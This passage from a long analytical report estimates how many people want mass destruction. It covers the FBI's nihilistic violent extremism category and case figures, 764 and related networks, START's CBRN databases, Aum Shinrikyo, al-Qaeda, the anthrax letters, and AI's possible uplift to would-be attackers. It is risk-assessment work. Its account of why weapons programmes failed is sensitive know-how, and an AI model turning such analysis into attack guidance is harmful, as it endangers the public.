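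Both estimates could be right, because Bostrom's includes people who want much less than extinction, such as extortionists. Kallenborn and Ackerman give good reasons to expect that few people want everyone dead, but those are much weaker reasons to expect that few would use a capability for mass destruction at all.

### What the record misses

The known cases include people who probably never meant to do anything. The Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola once said he would give his own life to press a button if it meant millions of people would die. He seems to fit Bostrom's definition of the apocalyptic residual almost perfectly, but he attacked nobody and died in 2020 at 87. He may have been sincere and simply never had such a button, or he may have wanted to shock people. *The desire to end the world* argues that people mostly satisfy this desire through art and literature, and counting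 violent fantasies as plans would greatly overstate the number of plotters.

Retelling can also inflate the record. In one version of the Chicago plot, a fascist group called the Order of the Rising Sun used 30 to 40 kilograms of typhoid bacteria to contaminate the water of Chicago and St Louis. This seems to be a garbled account of the plot by the two students, who were environmentalists and never carried out their attack. A researcher who believed both versions would count one failed plot as two cases, including one successful attack.

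Knutsson objected that the 2017 list, which philosophytorres had called "comprehensive", included only people who had expressed a wish to kill everyone. It left out anyone who had that wish, or whose morality implied that killing everyone would be right, but who had "simply kept quiet". This is a serious problem because a careful plotter has more reason to stay silent than someone who only wants attention. Torres recognises a related difficulty: some people might become dangerous only once they had the means. They may not have written a manifesto or joined a group, and some may not know what they would do.

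Early intervention hides other cases. If somebody gets help at a friend's urging, or is arrested for a minor offence, nobody may learn what they wanted. The same is true of people who hate humanity but kill only themselves. Carus's *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (2002) covers every case involving biological agents that he could find in public sources, yet a description of the book calls its inventory "clearly incomplete".

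Even a long and accurate list would not be a representative sample. Torres searched for people with extreme views, so the proportion of environmentalists or religious believers among the names partly reflects who writes manifestos and where a researcher looks. The number of names also doesn't show whether Bostrom's guess is right. Suppose a list contained 100 living people who would really use a weapon of mass destruction. If Bostrom is right that more than one person in a million would do so, the list omits at least 7,900 others. If his guess is 80 times too high, the list might include everyone.

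## What is nihilistic violence, and how common is it?

Lists of known plotters leave out people who kept their plans secret, but the police sometimes investigate people before they attack. Since 2025, the FBI has used the category nihilistic violent extremism (NVE) for people who hate society and want it to collapse. By November 2026, it had more than 1,474 open NVE cases, or about one for every 230,000 Americans. That is over four times Bostrom's guess of one in a million. But the category also includes people who blackmail children or make hoax calls to the police, many of whom may not want to kill anyone.

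### The FBI's definition

According to *A Terrorism of Vengeance* (Ware, 2025), the term first appeared in court documents in March 2025. The FBI applied it to people who commit crimes to further "political, social, or religious goals" that come mainly from hatred of society at large and a desire to make it collapse by spreading indiscriminate chaos and destruction.

The first part of the definition, a crime, is very broad. The FBI treats NVEs as a type of domestic violent extremist, which US intelligence agencies define as someone who uses force or violence dangerous to human life. But the NVE definition in the court documents requires only "criminal conduct", which could be possession of illegal images. In written testimony to the Senate in May 2026, *Statement of Kash Patel* (Patel, 2026), the FBI's director used a narrower definition that replaced "criminal conduct" with the threat or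 use of violence.

The parts of the definition about hatred and collapse don't narrow it much either. In Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, point out that most extremists hate society as a whole. White supremacists hate it for being multicultural, and jihadists hate it for tolerating many religions. Some people in both movements also favour accelerationism, the strategy of hastening society's collapse in order to replace it with something else. A fairly conventional neo-Nazi could therefore meet every part of the definition.

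Another problem is that many of the people in the category don't seem to have the political, social or religious goal it requires. Nihilism usually means the belief that nothing has value or purpose, and Clifford (2026), in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, argues that the term contradicts itself because a real nihilist would have no such goal. This is a good objection to the name, but it is less serious because a person can hate society without believing that nothing matters, so the FBI could fix the contradiction by choosing another name.

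### 764, the Order of Nine Angles and the fans of killers

The best-known NVE network is 764. Its members befriend children and vulnerable adults online, obtain sexual images or other compromising material, and use it to blackmail them into making more, harming themselves or attempting suicide. Victims are usually 10 to 17, though investigators have found some as young as nine. Some victims go on to recruit and abuse others. In April 2025 US authorities arrested two alleged leaders, aged 20 and 21, on charges of running an international child-exploitation enterprise.

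The US Justice Department says that 764 wants to bring down the current world order, including the US government. Clifford thinks there is little evidence that most participants want this. They seem to want sexual gratification, violent entertainment and a reputation within the network. The FBI has also cautioned that some people in these networks act for sex, status or a sense of belonging, and that investigators have to assess each case separately.

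764 belongs to a larger online scene called The Com, whose members also hack, publish people's private details and make false emergency calls. In August 2025 a member of Purgatory, a group in The Com, claimed responsibility for hoax reports of gunmen at several American universities, according to NCITE (2025), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

The Order of Nine Angles, a Satanist network that began in Britain, has a clearer ideology, which combines the occult with neo-Nazism and accelerationism. ISD's researchers note that its followers want to speed up society's collapse and build a "cleansed" one in its place, and that some have a long record of white supremacist violence. Most members of 764 seem to have no comparable goal that destruction would serve. Another neo-Nazi accelerationist group, No Lives Matter, publicly broke with 764 in 2024 because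 it thought 764 cared too much about Satanism and paedophilia and too little about the cause. The FBI classifies both as NVE.

A third set of people idolise earlier killers. Researchers call them the "true crime community", but unlike ordinary true-crime fans, they study school shootings in tactical detail and treat the shooters as celebrities. By October 2025 ISD had linked the community to 15 attacks or plots, all against schools. A 15-year-old girl in one of the community's circles killed two people at Abundant Life Christian School in Madison, Wisconsin, in December 2024, and then herself. In her manifesto she called humanity "filth", but she wrote almost entirely about her own life and gave no political aim.

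Some suspects in NVE cases are children who may themselves be victims. In May 2025 a 14-year-old from Oregon planned to set off explosives and shoot people at a shopping mall in Kelso, Washington, and then die. His lawyer said he had joined a chat connected to 764 after other children bullied him. An FBI agent said the boy felt trapped there and feared that members would attack his family if he left. It is hard to know how much of the plan was his own.

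### The Casap case

*Nihilistic Violent Extremism*, a May 2025 Just Security article in favour of the new term, describes the second case in which the FBI used it. Investigators said that Nikita Casap, a 17-year-old from Waukesha, Wisconsin, killed his mother and stepfather and lived with their bodies for weeks before his arrest in Kansas in March 2025. They said he had wanted money and independence so that he could assassinate Donald Trump and start a revolution.

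The evidence that Casap had a political motive is unusually strong. Sherman (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes a document on Casap's phone about saving "the white race" from "Jewish controlled" politicians. According to NCITE, investigators also found material about the Order of Nine Angles and statements admiring Hitler. Casap had also been in touch with people abroad who encouraged him.

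Casap wanted to "Accelerate the Collapse", which fits part of the FBI's definition, but his goal was a white supremacist revolution. Even the article that defends the term concludes that he probably belonged in the FBI's existing category for racially motivated extremists.

### The Annunciation church shooting

On 27 August 2025 a 23-year-old attacked a Mass at Annunciation, a Catholic church and school in Minneapolis. Pupils were there because it was the first week of term. The attacker barricaded the doors, then shot at the children in the pews, killing two and injuring at least 17 other people.

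The motive is much less clear than Casap's. Ware notes that the attacker's material threatened Trump and glorified white supremacist terrorists. The attacker had once belonged to the parish, so the motive could have been a personal grudge. In a last letter to family and friends, the attacker described having a "twisted mind" and wanting to commit a final act against the world after thinking about it "for years".

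NCITE thinks the attack resembles others from online nihilistic communities, and the best evidence for this is the writing on the attacker's guns and equipment. It refers to the killers at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the École Polytechnique in Montreal, a synagogue in Pittsburgh and Abundant Life. The Pittsburgh killer hated Jews, the Montreal killer hated feminists, and the girl at Abundant Life had no political cause. Somebody who admires all of them probably cares more about the killing than about any of their reasons. The attacker may also have been hostile to Catholics or had a grudge against the parish, and the writing doesn't show which motive mattered most.

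### What the case numbers count

News reports have mixed up several figures. The table separates them.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---:|---|
| August 2025 | over 250 | Open FBI investigations of people affiliated with NVE |
| September 2025 | 1,700 | All FBI domestic terrorism investigations |
| September 2025 | 300% rise | Cases opened that year, compared with the same period in 2024 |
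| December 2025 | over 350 | FBI investigations connected to 764 and other NVE groups |
| November 2026 | over 1,474 | Pending FBI cases of NVE |

The confusion began on 16 September 2025, when Patel told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the FBI had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations, "a large chunk of which" were NVE (Phillips, 2025, *FBI’s Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated*). So 1,700 is the total for every kind of domestic terrorism. If 250 to 350 of those cases were NVE, the "large chunk" was about one-seventh to one-fifth of the total.

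The 300 per cent figure is harder to interpret. The Washington Times (2025) applied it to the 1,700 investigations, but Phillips quotes Patel as referring to cases opened that year. An agency can open four times as many new cases without its total quadrupling, because the total includes older cases that are still open. It is also unclear whether Patel meant NVE cases or all domestic terrorism cases. The written testimony for the hearing, *Statement of Kash Patel* (Patel, 2025), includes neither figure and never mentions NVE.

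The latest figure comes from the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, who testified to a House committee on 18 November 2026. According to IANS's *US* (2026), a news agency report, Raia reported more than 1,474 pending cases and said that cases had risen by about 85 per cent that year. If the total rose by that much, there were about 800 cases at the start of the year, but NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025) reports just over 350 in December 2025. The December figure may have covered fewer kinds of case, or the 85 per cent may refer to newly opened cases.

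The number of FBI cases can grow much faster than the number of dangerous people. The FBI has set up a unit that brings together specialists in terrorism and in crimes against children, and it may now label some cases as nihilistic violent extremism that it would once have treated only as child abuse. Public warnings also lead more parents and victims to come forward. But the total also leaves out people the FBI has never heard of.

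Attacks are much rarer than investigations. ISD counted at least eight incidents of mass violence in the United States in 2024 with links to nihilistic subcultures. That is about one for every 42 million people, similar to the rates for mass shootings and vehicle attacks. ISD's researchers say attacks or foiled plots happen nearly every week. At about fifty a year, that would be one for every seven million people. Most of the known plots were against a single school or other local target.

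Figures from other countries measure different things. NCITE had identified several dozen cases outside the United States by August 2025. Canada became the first country to list 764 as a terrorist entity. The listing gives Canadian authorities more legal powers against the network but doesn't show how many Canadians belong to it. In Britain, people can refer someone they are worried about to a terrorism-prevention programme called Prevent. In the year to March 2024, the largest category of referrals was for people who were vulnerable but had no ideology and posed no terrorism risk. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, nevertheless warned of a new threat from young loners fixated on extreme violence after a 17-year-old stabbed several girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024.

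### Is it a useful category?

Ware thinks the FBI has noticed a real change. Attackers are getting younger, their beliefs are more jumbled, and many are suicidal. In January 2025, for example, a Black teenager in Nashville killed a classmate after absorbing both white supremacism and the ideas of "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Older labels such as "far right" don't explain someone like him well. Ware thinks such attackers have more in common with earlier school shooters, whose attacks the authorities used to dismiss as meaningless.

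The change also began before it had a name. In 2020 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, described extremists with a "salad bar of ideologies" whose real interest was the violence. NCITE reviewed past federal cases and found more than two dozen arrests that fitted the new category. A shared term could help police forces notice when they are investigating the same network.

The journalist Ken Klippenstein, who first reported the term, argued that the government had invented it to replace the Biden administration's focus on anti-government extremism and draw attention away from Trump's supporters and white supremacists. The May 2025 article in Just Security calls this overstated because officials had long struggled to classify such cases. But Ware, who generally welcomes the category, told Sherman that it could become "a blanket term that obscures or even excuses" white supremacy.

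That has already happened in some cases, whatever the government intended. Besides Casap, Clifford points to the shooting at the Islamic Center of San Diego in May 2026, which several news outlets linked to NVE. The attackers' apparent manifesto is 75 pages long and mentions nihilism once, as something to fight. Its writers call themselves neo-Nazi accelerationists.

The label also affects which threat looks deadliest. The Anti-Defamation League, which tracks extremism, linked every extremist killing it identified in the United States in 2024 to the far right. ISD found that nihilistic attacks that year killed twice as many people as ideological ones. Both findings can be correct, because a count of extremist killings may leave out killers with no ideology. If a government classified all these deaths as NVE, white supremacist violence could appear to decline even if none of it had been prevented.

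Clifford wants to abolish the category, classify the neo-Nazi groups with other neo-Nazis again, and stop treating 764 as a terrorism problem. Being an FBI counterterrorism priority may help 764 recruit, since Clifford has seen members boast that they now rank with Islamic State. ISD's researchers would keep the category of nihilistic violence, but only for people with no ideological aim. ISD's proposal is better for attackers like the girl in Madison, who had no political cause and weren't abusing children for status. Under either proposal, there is no good reason to count Casap and a teenage blackmailer as the same kind of offender.

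It would still be hard to decide which attacks count as nihilistic. Ware calls the Palm Springs clinic bombing perhaps the purest nihilistic attack so far, but ISD's researchers think the bomber acted on a definite moral belief. They note that he apparently called nihilists "sociopathic" online.

### Would they use a weapon of mass destruction?

Somebody's reason for wanting society to collapse matters less for Bostrom's argument. A neo-Nazi who destroyed a city to start a race war would kill as many people as someone who did it out of hatred for everybody. Committed accelerationists are less nihilistic than most members of 764 but more worrying, because they have a reason to want destruction on a huge scale, although they usually expect their own side to survive it.

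Most of the harm in these cases is on a much smaller scale than mass destruction. Coercing a child into self-harm is extremely cruel, but it gives the abuser control over one victim and something to show other members. There is no reason to assume that the same person wants a million strangers to die. Talk of ending the world may be a style that members copy to seem frightening. Among people surveyed about chaos, too, far more say that society should burn than do anything about it.

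Status-seeking could still lead someone to use a more destructive weapon if one were easy to get. The true crime community already admires killers, and a young man who wanted to be the most famous killer might choose whatever weapon killed the most people. At present, the culture favours attacks that need little preparation. The researcher Marc-André Argentino describes a strategy of wearing out the authorities with low-effort, chaotic events, such as school shootings and hoax calls.

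Many of these attackers are also suicidal, like many earlier mass shooters, so the risk of dying doesn't deter them. The terrorism scholar Simon Purdue warns that nihilism itself weakens the instinct for self-preservation, which would bring more people closer to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Ware suggests that suicide prevention might work as counterterrorism, which makes sense if the wish to die often comes first.

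None of the American cases described here involved a workable plan to kill many thousands of people. The Kelso plot involved explosives and a shooting at one mall, and the Annunciation attacker fired on one congregation. Raia's total doesn't separate blackmailers from people planning massacres, so it could include a few much more ambitious plots. Casap had the largest aim of anyone here, a second American revolution, which might have killed enormous numbers of people. But he planned to assassinate one man and was relying on millions of others to fight the revolution.

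## What happened when groups and individuals sought weapons of mass destruction?

Some groups have gone much further than Casap and tried to get weapons that could kill thousands of people. The richest of them, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, had its own chemists and more than $1 billion, but its two deadliest attacks killed only about 20 people. Attacks like these are very rare, perhaps because hardly anybody wants to carry them out, or because the people who want to can't make the weapons.

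### What the databases record

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps a public database of ideologically motivated attempts to get or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced an early version with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. By June 2024, the database had 593 events (Binder, 2025, *Foundational Datasets*).

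Many of these events were plots that the plotters abandoned or the police stopped. Only 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. They killed at least 546 people, an average of about two each, and injured at least 5,845. Binder could confirm deaths in only 65 of the 284, though 28 cases had too little information to count the dead.

More than four-fifths of the attacks involved chemicals, and only 28 involved a biological agent. Since 2011, every biological attack in the database has used a toxin, which is a poison that living things produce. A toxin can kill, but it can't spread from person to person as a disease can. The last radiological attack was in 2009. About 3 per cent of the events were attempts to get nuclear material.

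At least 122 of the attacks took place during insurgencies, in countries such as Iraq and Afghanistan. An insurgent who uses gas against an army base may not want to kill a whole city. Since 2021, all recorded attacks have been in Russia and Ukraine. Events of every kind have become less common since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten.

Threats and hoaxes are far more common than attacks. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* confirmed 180 cases involving biological agents between 1900 and 2000, of which 137 were only threats or hoaxes. In 21 cases somebody used an agent or tried to. Ten people died, all in ordinary crimes such as the murder of a relative for money.

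| Source | What it covers | Period | Cases | Attacks or attempts | Known deaths |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Binder | Ideological events, all weapon types | 1990–June 2024 | 593 | 284 | 546 |
| Binder | Criminal events, all weapon types | Mostly 2014–23 | 71 | 48 | 64 |
| *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* | Confirmed biological cases, any motive | 1900–2000 | 180 | 21 | 10 |

Criminals can be as deadly as terrorists. START also keeps a list of 541 people who have used or sought such weapons since 1932. Twelve of them acted alone and killed at least five people each, and all twelve were criminals without an ideology. Only one is known to have had an advanced education, so a person without much training can poison several people. But the twelve killed 203 people in total, an average of 17 each, which is within the range of a mass shooting.

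The 284 attacks average about eight a year, or one a year for every 800 million people in the world. The rate of mass public shootings in the United States is about 40 times higher. Most American adults could get a gun, but nobody knows how many people could make a nerve agent. We therefore can't work out how often people with access attack, so the comparison is weak evidence about what people want.

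### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best case for studying what happens when a group both wants weapons of mass destruction and has money to pursue them. It began as a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. It had three times as many members in Russia and assets of more than $1 billion, according to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*. Its recruits included trained scientists, such as its chief chemist, who had a master's degree and reportedly joined because Aum's laboratories were better than his university's.

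Japanese investigators concentrated on Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons, which had killed people, and largely ignored its biological ones. Most of what is known about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Bleek worked on the early stages of that research.

Asahara's beliefs became more dangerous in stages. In 1985 he predicted an apocalypse and said that he and his followers could prevent it. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only Aum's members would survive. Finally he taught that they should bring it about. By 1991 he was describing Armageddon as necessary to purify the world, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. He also preached more and more about *poa*, a Buddhist term he used to present killing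 as a way to save the victim's soul.

The violence grew in stages too. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned to avoid attention from the authorities. The next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars on an election campaign and won hardly any votes. Bleek thinks this defeat turned the cult from preparing for the apocalypse to trying to start it. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* describes mass murder as part of Asahara's plan to take control of Japan, so Aum wanted to kill a great many people but still needed a country left to rule.

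The cult's biological programme failed. In 1990 members drove trucks past two US naval bases, Japan's parliament, the Imperial Palace and an airport, spraying a liquid they believed was deadly. Nobody fell ill. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the liquid, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 the cult sprayed a different agent from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell. The police collected samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack two years later.

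Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had a harmful organism. It didn't dare buy one from an ordinary supplier because the police might have traced the purchase. But getting one would probably not have been enough, because the cult was also bad at producing and spreading what it had. The head of the biological programme had studied viruses and lacked practical experience with bacteria, which Danzig thinks was crucial. At the launch of his study, he said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a feel that comes only from working with them (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

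Poor management added to Aum's problems. The cult started large-scale production before it had any evidence that its organisms were dangerous. In late 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. Members also spent time on much stranger projects. Some went to Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium for a nuclear bomb. A more disciplined group with the same money might have done considerably better.

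Aum's chemists were more successful. They made sarin, a nerve agent, and the cult used it against a rival religious leader in March 1994. According to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, the sprayer broke down and contaminated the attackers instead. On 27 June 1994 members released sarin in the town of Matsumoto and killed seven people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo underground. Zanders gives the toll as 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. Two more victims, one from each attack, died years later without recovering. Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018.

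The two attacks together killed fewer people than the arsonist at the Kyoto animation studio, who worked alone and had almost no money. Aum would probably have killed more people with a simpler weapon.

Roughly a dozen members of Aum's inner circle carried out its killings and attacks. They were about one in 800 of the cult's Japanese members, or one in ten million people in Japan. Ordinary members helped to run the weapons facilities, often without knowing what they were for. The dozen attackers didn't decide independently to kill. They all followed Asahara, and Bleek thinks that their earlier crimes made it harder for them to refuse or leave. Some of them would probably never have killed anybody if they hadn't met him. A charismatic leader can therefore greatly increase the fraction of his followers who are willing to commit mass murder.

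### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda's leaders sought weapons of mass destruction for years but never came close to having one. Osama bin Laden said in 1998 that acquiring them was his religious duty. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, led the US government's effort to find out what the group had achieved. His *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* describes a patient, decade-long attempt to steal or build a nuclear bomb. As part of this attempt, the group apparently paid for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s and received a fake.

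Bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, ran a separate project to use anthrax against the United States. In a 1999 memo, which a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, Zawahiri wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. But Asahara decided after his failures that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

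The US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 destroyed the camps and laboratories where most of this work took place. Mowatt-Larssen thinks the disruption may explain why no attack followed. He also suggests that al-Qaeda may have failed to get anything powerful enough to satisfy its leaders after 11 September, or that some of its threats may have been bluster. In June 2003 the US government warned that al-Qaeda would very probably carry out an attack with such weapons within two years. It didn't, and Mowatt-Larssen acknowledges that many people suspect officials of exaggerating the threat for political reasons, especially after the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons.

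Al-Qaeda's leaders took little interest in simple poisons, though their training camps taught recruits about them. When a cell in Bahrain planned to release poison gas on the New York subway, Zawahiri cancelled the attack "for something better". Mowatt-Larssen infers that al-Qaeda chose weapons for the damage they would do, not for how easy they were to get. If he is right, the absence of small chemical attacks by the core group is almost no evidence of whether it would have used a nuclear bomb.

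Al-Qaeda sometimes held back. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks of 11 September, told the Al Jazeera journalist Yosri Fouda in 2002 that the planners had first considered crashing planes into nuclear power stations. They decided against it for the time being because they feared things would get out of hand. He may have been trying to make the group sound responsible, but he had little reason to invent a plan and then say the group had been afraid to carry it out. So even people who were ready to kill thousands may have been wary of a disaster they couldn't control.

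### The anthrax letters

The most serious biological attack in recent American history probably came from somebody who already had access to anthrax. A week after 11 September 2001, somebody began posting letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), five people died and 22 fell ill in total, half of them with the more dangerous form of the disease, which comes from breathing in spores.

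The FBI spent 600,000 working hours on the case and interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses. For years it focused on a scientist named Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him about $5.8 million in a settlement. It then turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins died from an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In February 2010 the Justice Department concluded that Ivins had acted alone and closed the case.

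Investigators had traced the spores to a flask in Ivins's laboratory. They also pointed to his late nights there shortly before the letters went out, his mental health problems, and the troubles of his vaccine programme. They theorised that he hoped a scare would make people value his work again.

The National Research Council reviewed the science at the FBI's request and found it weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the original source, but the spores could have come from somewhere else. The reviewers couldn't tell how much skill the sender had needed, and thought that preparing the spores could have taken from a few days to several months. KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011) reported that the science alone could not prove Ivins guilty. But the reviewers didn't examine the rest of the evidence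 and took no position on his guilt. He remains the most likely suspect, though the case against him never went to trial.

If Ivins did send the letters, he had the right organism and years of experience with it, both of which Aum lacked. But the letters don't look like an attempt to kill as many people as possible. The first ones told the reader to take penicillin and the later ones said they contained anthrax, warnings that someone who wanted a massacre would have had no reason to give.

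The case also suggests that the rate of attacks among insiders could be fairly high. If about 10,000 Americans had similar access in each of the past 25 years, one attacker would amount to a rate of one in 250,000 a year, at least five times the rate at which airline pilots deliberately crash their planes. But with only one case, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 10 million to one in 45,000. This is also the rate for sending poisoned letters, a much smaller crime than mass destruction.

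Other insiders have caused harm on a small scale. In the 1960s a Japanese doctor, Mitsuru Suzuki, infected about 66 patients and colleagues, apparently because he was angry about how his superiors treated him. In every attack in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* that made somebody ill, the attacker had at least basic scientific or medical training.

### Recent prosecutions

The best-documented recent cases involve poison and small numbers of intended victims. Michail Chkhikvishvili, a Georgian who led a neo-Nazi group called the Maniac Murder Cult, pleaded guilty in a New York court in November 2025 to soliciting violent crimes and distributing instructions for making bombs and ricin, a toxin. He wanted to kill many children, and planned for a follower dressed as Santa Claus to hand out poisoned sweets to Jewish children in New York. The plan depended on the follower, who was an undercover FBI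 employee, so nobody was hurt.

Axel Rudakubana, the teenager who killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, had also made ricin, a poison that people often describe as a weapon of mass destruction. Police found it in his home, along with an al-Qaeda training manual. In January 2025 he pleaded guilty to the murders and to making the toxin, and a judge sentenced him to at least 52 years in prison. There is no evidence that he used the ricin on anyone. He carried out the attack with a kitchen knife and never explained why he chose it over the poison.

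In November 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor and accused him of preparing ricin for a terrorist attack. Medicine was already the most common professional background among the people in START's list whose training is known. A toxin has to reach each victim separately, so even if the accusation is true, the plan was probably to poison a crowd at most.

### No wish or no means?

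The small number of attacks is consistent with two very different worlds. In one, 8,000 people want to cause mass destruction and one in 10,000 of them has the ability. In the other, only eight people want to, but one in ten of them has the ability. Both worlds have an average of 0.8 capable attackers, so their databases of attacks would look much the same. But if a new technology gave everybody the ability, the first world would have 8,000 attackers and the second would have eight.

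Abandoned plots help somewhat in telling these worlds apart. START knows of 32 cases of plotters giving up on a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. In 12 of them, the plotters went on to plan an attack with ordinary weapons, so at least those plotters had not lost the wish to kill. A British couple, for example, planned an attack with ricin in 2016 and then switched to a bomb. In Sydney in 2017, an Islamic State cell gave up on a chemical attack, tried to get a bomb onto a plane, and went back to the chemical plan when that failed. Police stopped them before they could carry it out.

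These people seem to have cared more about killing than about the weapon, which supports the view that difficulty prevents some attacks. But a couple who would settle for a homemade bomb may have wanted to kill dozens of people, and we can't assume they would have destroyed a city. Binder suspects that other successful bombers and gunmen may have considered chemical or biological weapons first and given up without anybody finding out. If so, difficulty has put off more people than the records show.

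The Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik might be one of them. In his manifesto he recommended biological weapons, especially anthrax, but Bleek notes that there is no evidence he ever had any. In 2011 he killed 77 people with a bomb and guns. He chose most of his victims because they belonged to the youth wing of a political party he hated, and anthrax would have been a poor way to single them out. So a lack of means may not be the only reason he didn't kill more people.

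The Rajneeshees are better evidence that some people don't want mass death even when they could kill more people. In 1984, members of this religious cult made about 751 people ill by contaminating salad bars in Oregon with bacteria that cause food poisoning. It is the largest biological attack in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, and it killed nobody. The cult had a laboratory, skilled members and a working method, but it wanted to keep local people from voting in an election, so it only needed them to be too sick to leave home.

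Islamic State is harder to interpret. It governed millions of people, held a city with university laboratories for three years, and repeatedly attacked its enemies with chemical weapons between 2014 and 2017, so it clearly had no moral objection to them. Yet Binder finds that insurgent groups have shown very little interest in biological weapons. He thinks that this is mainly because they have limited technical resources, but that they may also have judged other weapons more useful. An army trying to hold territory has good reason to avoid starting an epidemic there.

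People who already have the skills provide the most direct test, because difficulty can't explain why they don't attack. If all of Sotos's 180,000 experienced authors had been able to cause mass destruction for 25 years, and one in a million had tried each year, we would expect four or five attempts. No such attempts are known, and the chance of seeing none under those assumptions is about one in 90. But hardly any of these scientists could have done it, which makes the test much weaker. If only one in ten had the ability, we would expect about 0.45 attempts, and seeing none would be unsurprising.

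Scientists may also be less willing than other people to use a weapon of mass destruction, because they have careers to lose and had to be stable and patient enough to finish their training. No database includes the people who would use such a weapon only if it were easy, and most of those people are not scientists.

The history suggests that very few people will spend years on such a project. Over more than half a century, the known groups that both wanted mass death and worked hard to get the means are R.I.S.E., Aum, al-Qaeda and perhaps a few others. Governments have good reasons to look for such groups and to publicise the ones they catch, so there probably haven't been hundreds of others as large as Aum. Small groups are much easier to miss. Even Aum sprayed what it thought were deadly germs over its neighbours in 1993 without the police realising what it was doing. If it had given up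 then, its biological programme might never have become known.

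## Do the people who would do it lack the ability, and does AI supply it?

Aum Shinrikyo had money and about a dozen willing killers, but it failed to produce a deadly organism. Dario Amodei thinks that this kind of gap between motive and ability has protected the world so far, and that AI could close it. Lone attackers rarely seem to have scientific skills, though organised terrorists are often well educated. In trials, AI has helped beginners a great deal with biology questions on a screen and at most a little with laboratory work. But the largest laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

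### Motive and ability

Amodei argues that killing on a huge scale takes both motive and ability. A disturbed loner can shoot people at a school but probably can't release a plague. Someone who could release one probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose. He therefore suspects that people with the ability are less likely than others to have the motive, though he acknowledges exceptions such as Kaczynski, Ivins and Aum.

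AI could break this link by giving the skill to people who have only the motive. Amodei worries less about a chatbot that recites facts than about one that guides an average person through a difficult process over weeks or months, helping when something goes wrong, much as technical support helps people who don't understand computers. A loner would have a virologist's ability without the years of training that few unstable people complete.

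The correlation between willingness and ability matters because only people with both are potential attackers. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are willing to cause mass destruction, which is Bostrom's one in a million, and that a million people are able to. If the two traits were unrelated, we would expect one person to have both. The table also gives the expected number if able people are a tenth as likely as the average person to be willing, or ten times as likely. It then shows how many people would have both if AI gave the ability to one in a hundred of the willing people who lacked it.

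| Willingness among able people | Willing and able before AI | Willing and able after AI | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A tenth of the average | 0.1 | 80 | 800-fold |
| Average | 1 | 81 | 81-fold |
| Ten times the average | 10 | 90 | 9-fold |

The number after AI is similar in every row because nearly all the willing people lacked the ability before AI. So Amodei's conclusion depends on there being many willing people without the skill and on AI giving it to some of them, not on a negative correlation. The correlation mainly affects what we can learn from the past. If it is strongly negative, the fact that scientists hardly ever attack is weak evidence that other people wouldn't.

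### Are violent people less able?

Research on terrorists' education seems to contradict Amodei. For *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog collected biographical details of several hundred members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. These men were much more likely than their countrymen to have gone to university, and nearly half of those whose subject was known had studied engineering. In an earlier study, the economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková found that Hezbollah fighters who died in action were somewhat better educated than other Lebanese, and less likely to be poor.

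Gambetta and Hertog doubt that the groups simply recruited engineers to build bombs. They think that many graduates were angry because their countries had few good jobs for them, and that engineering attracts more people who like order and clear answers. But jihadists who grew up in Western countries tended to be less educated.

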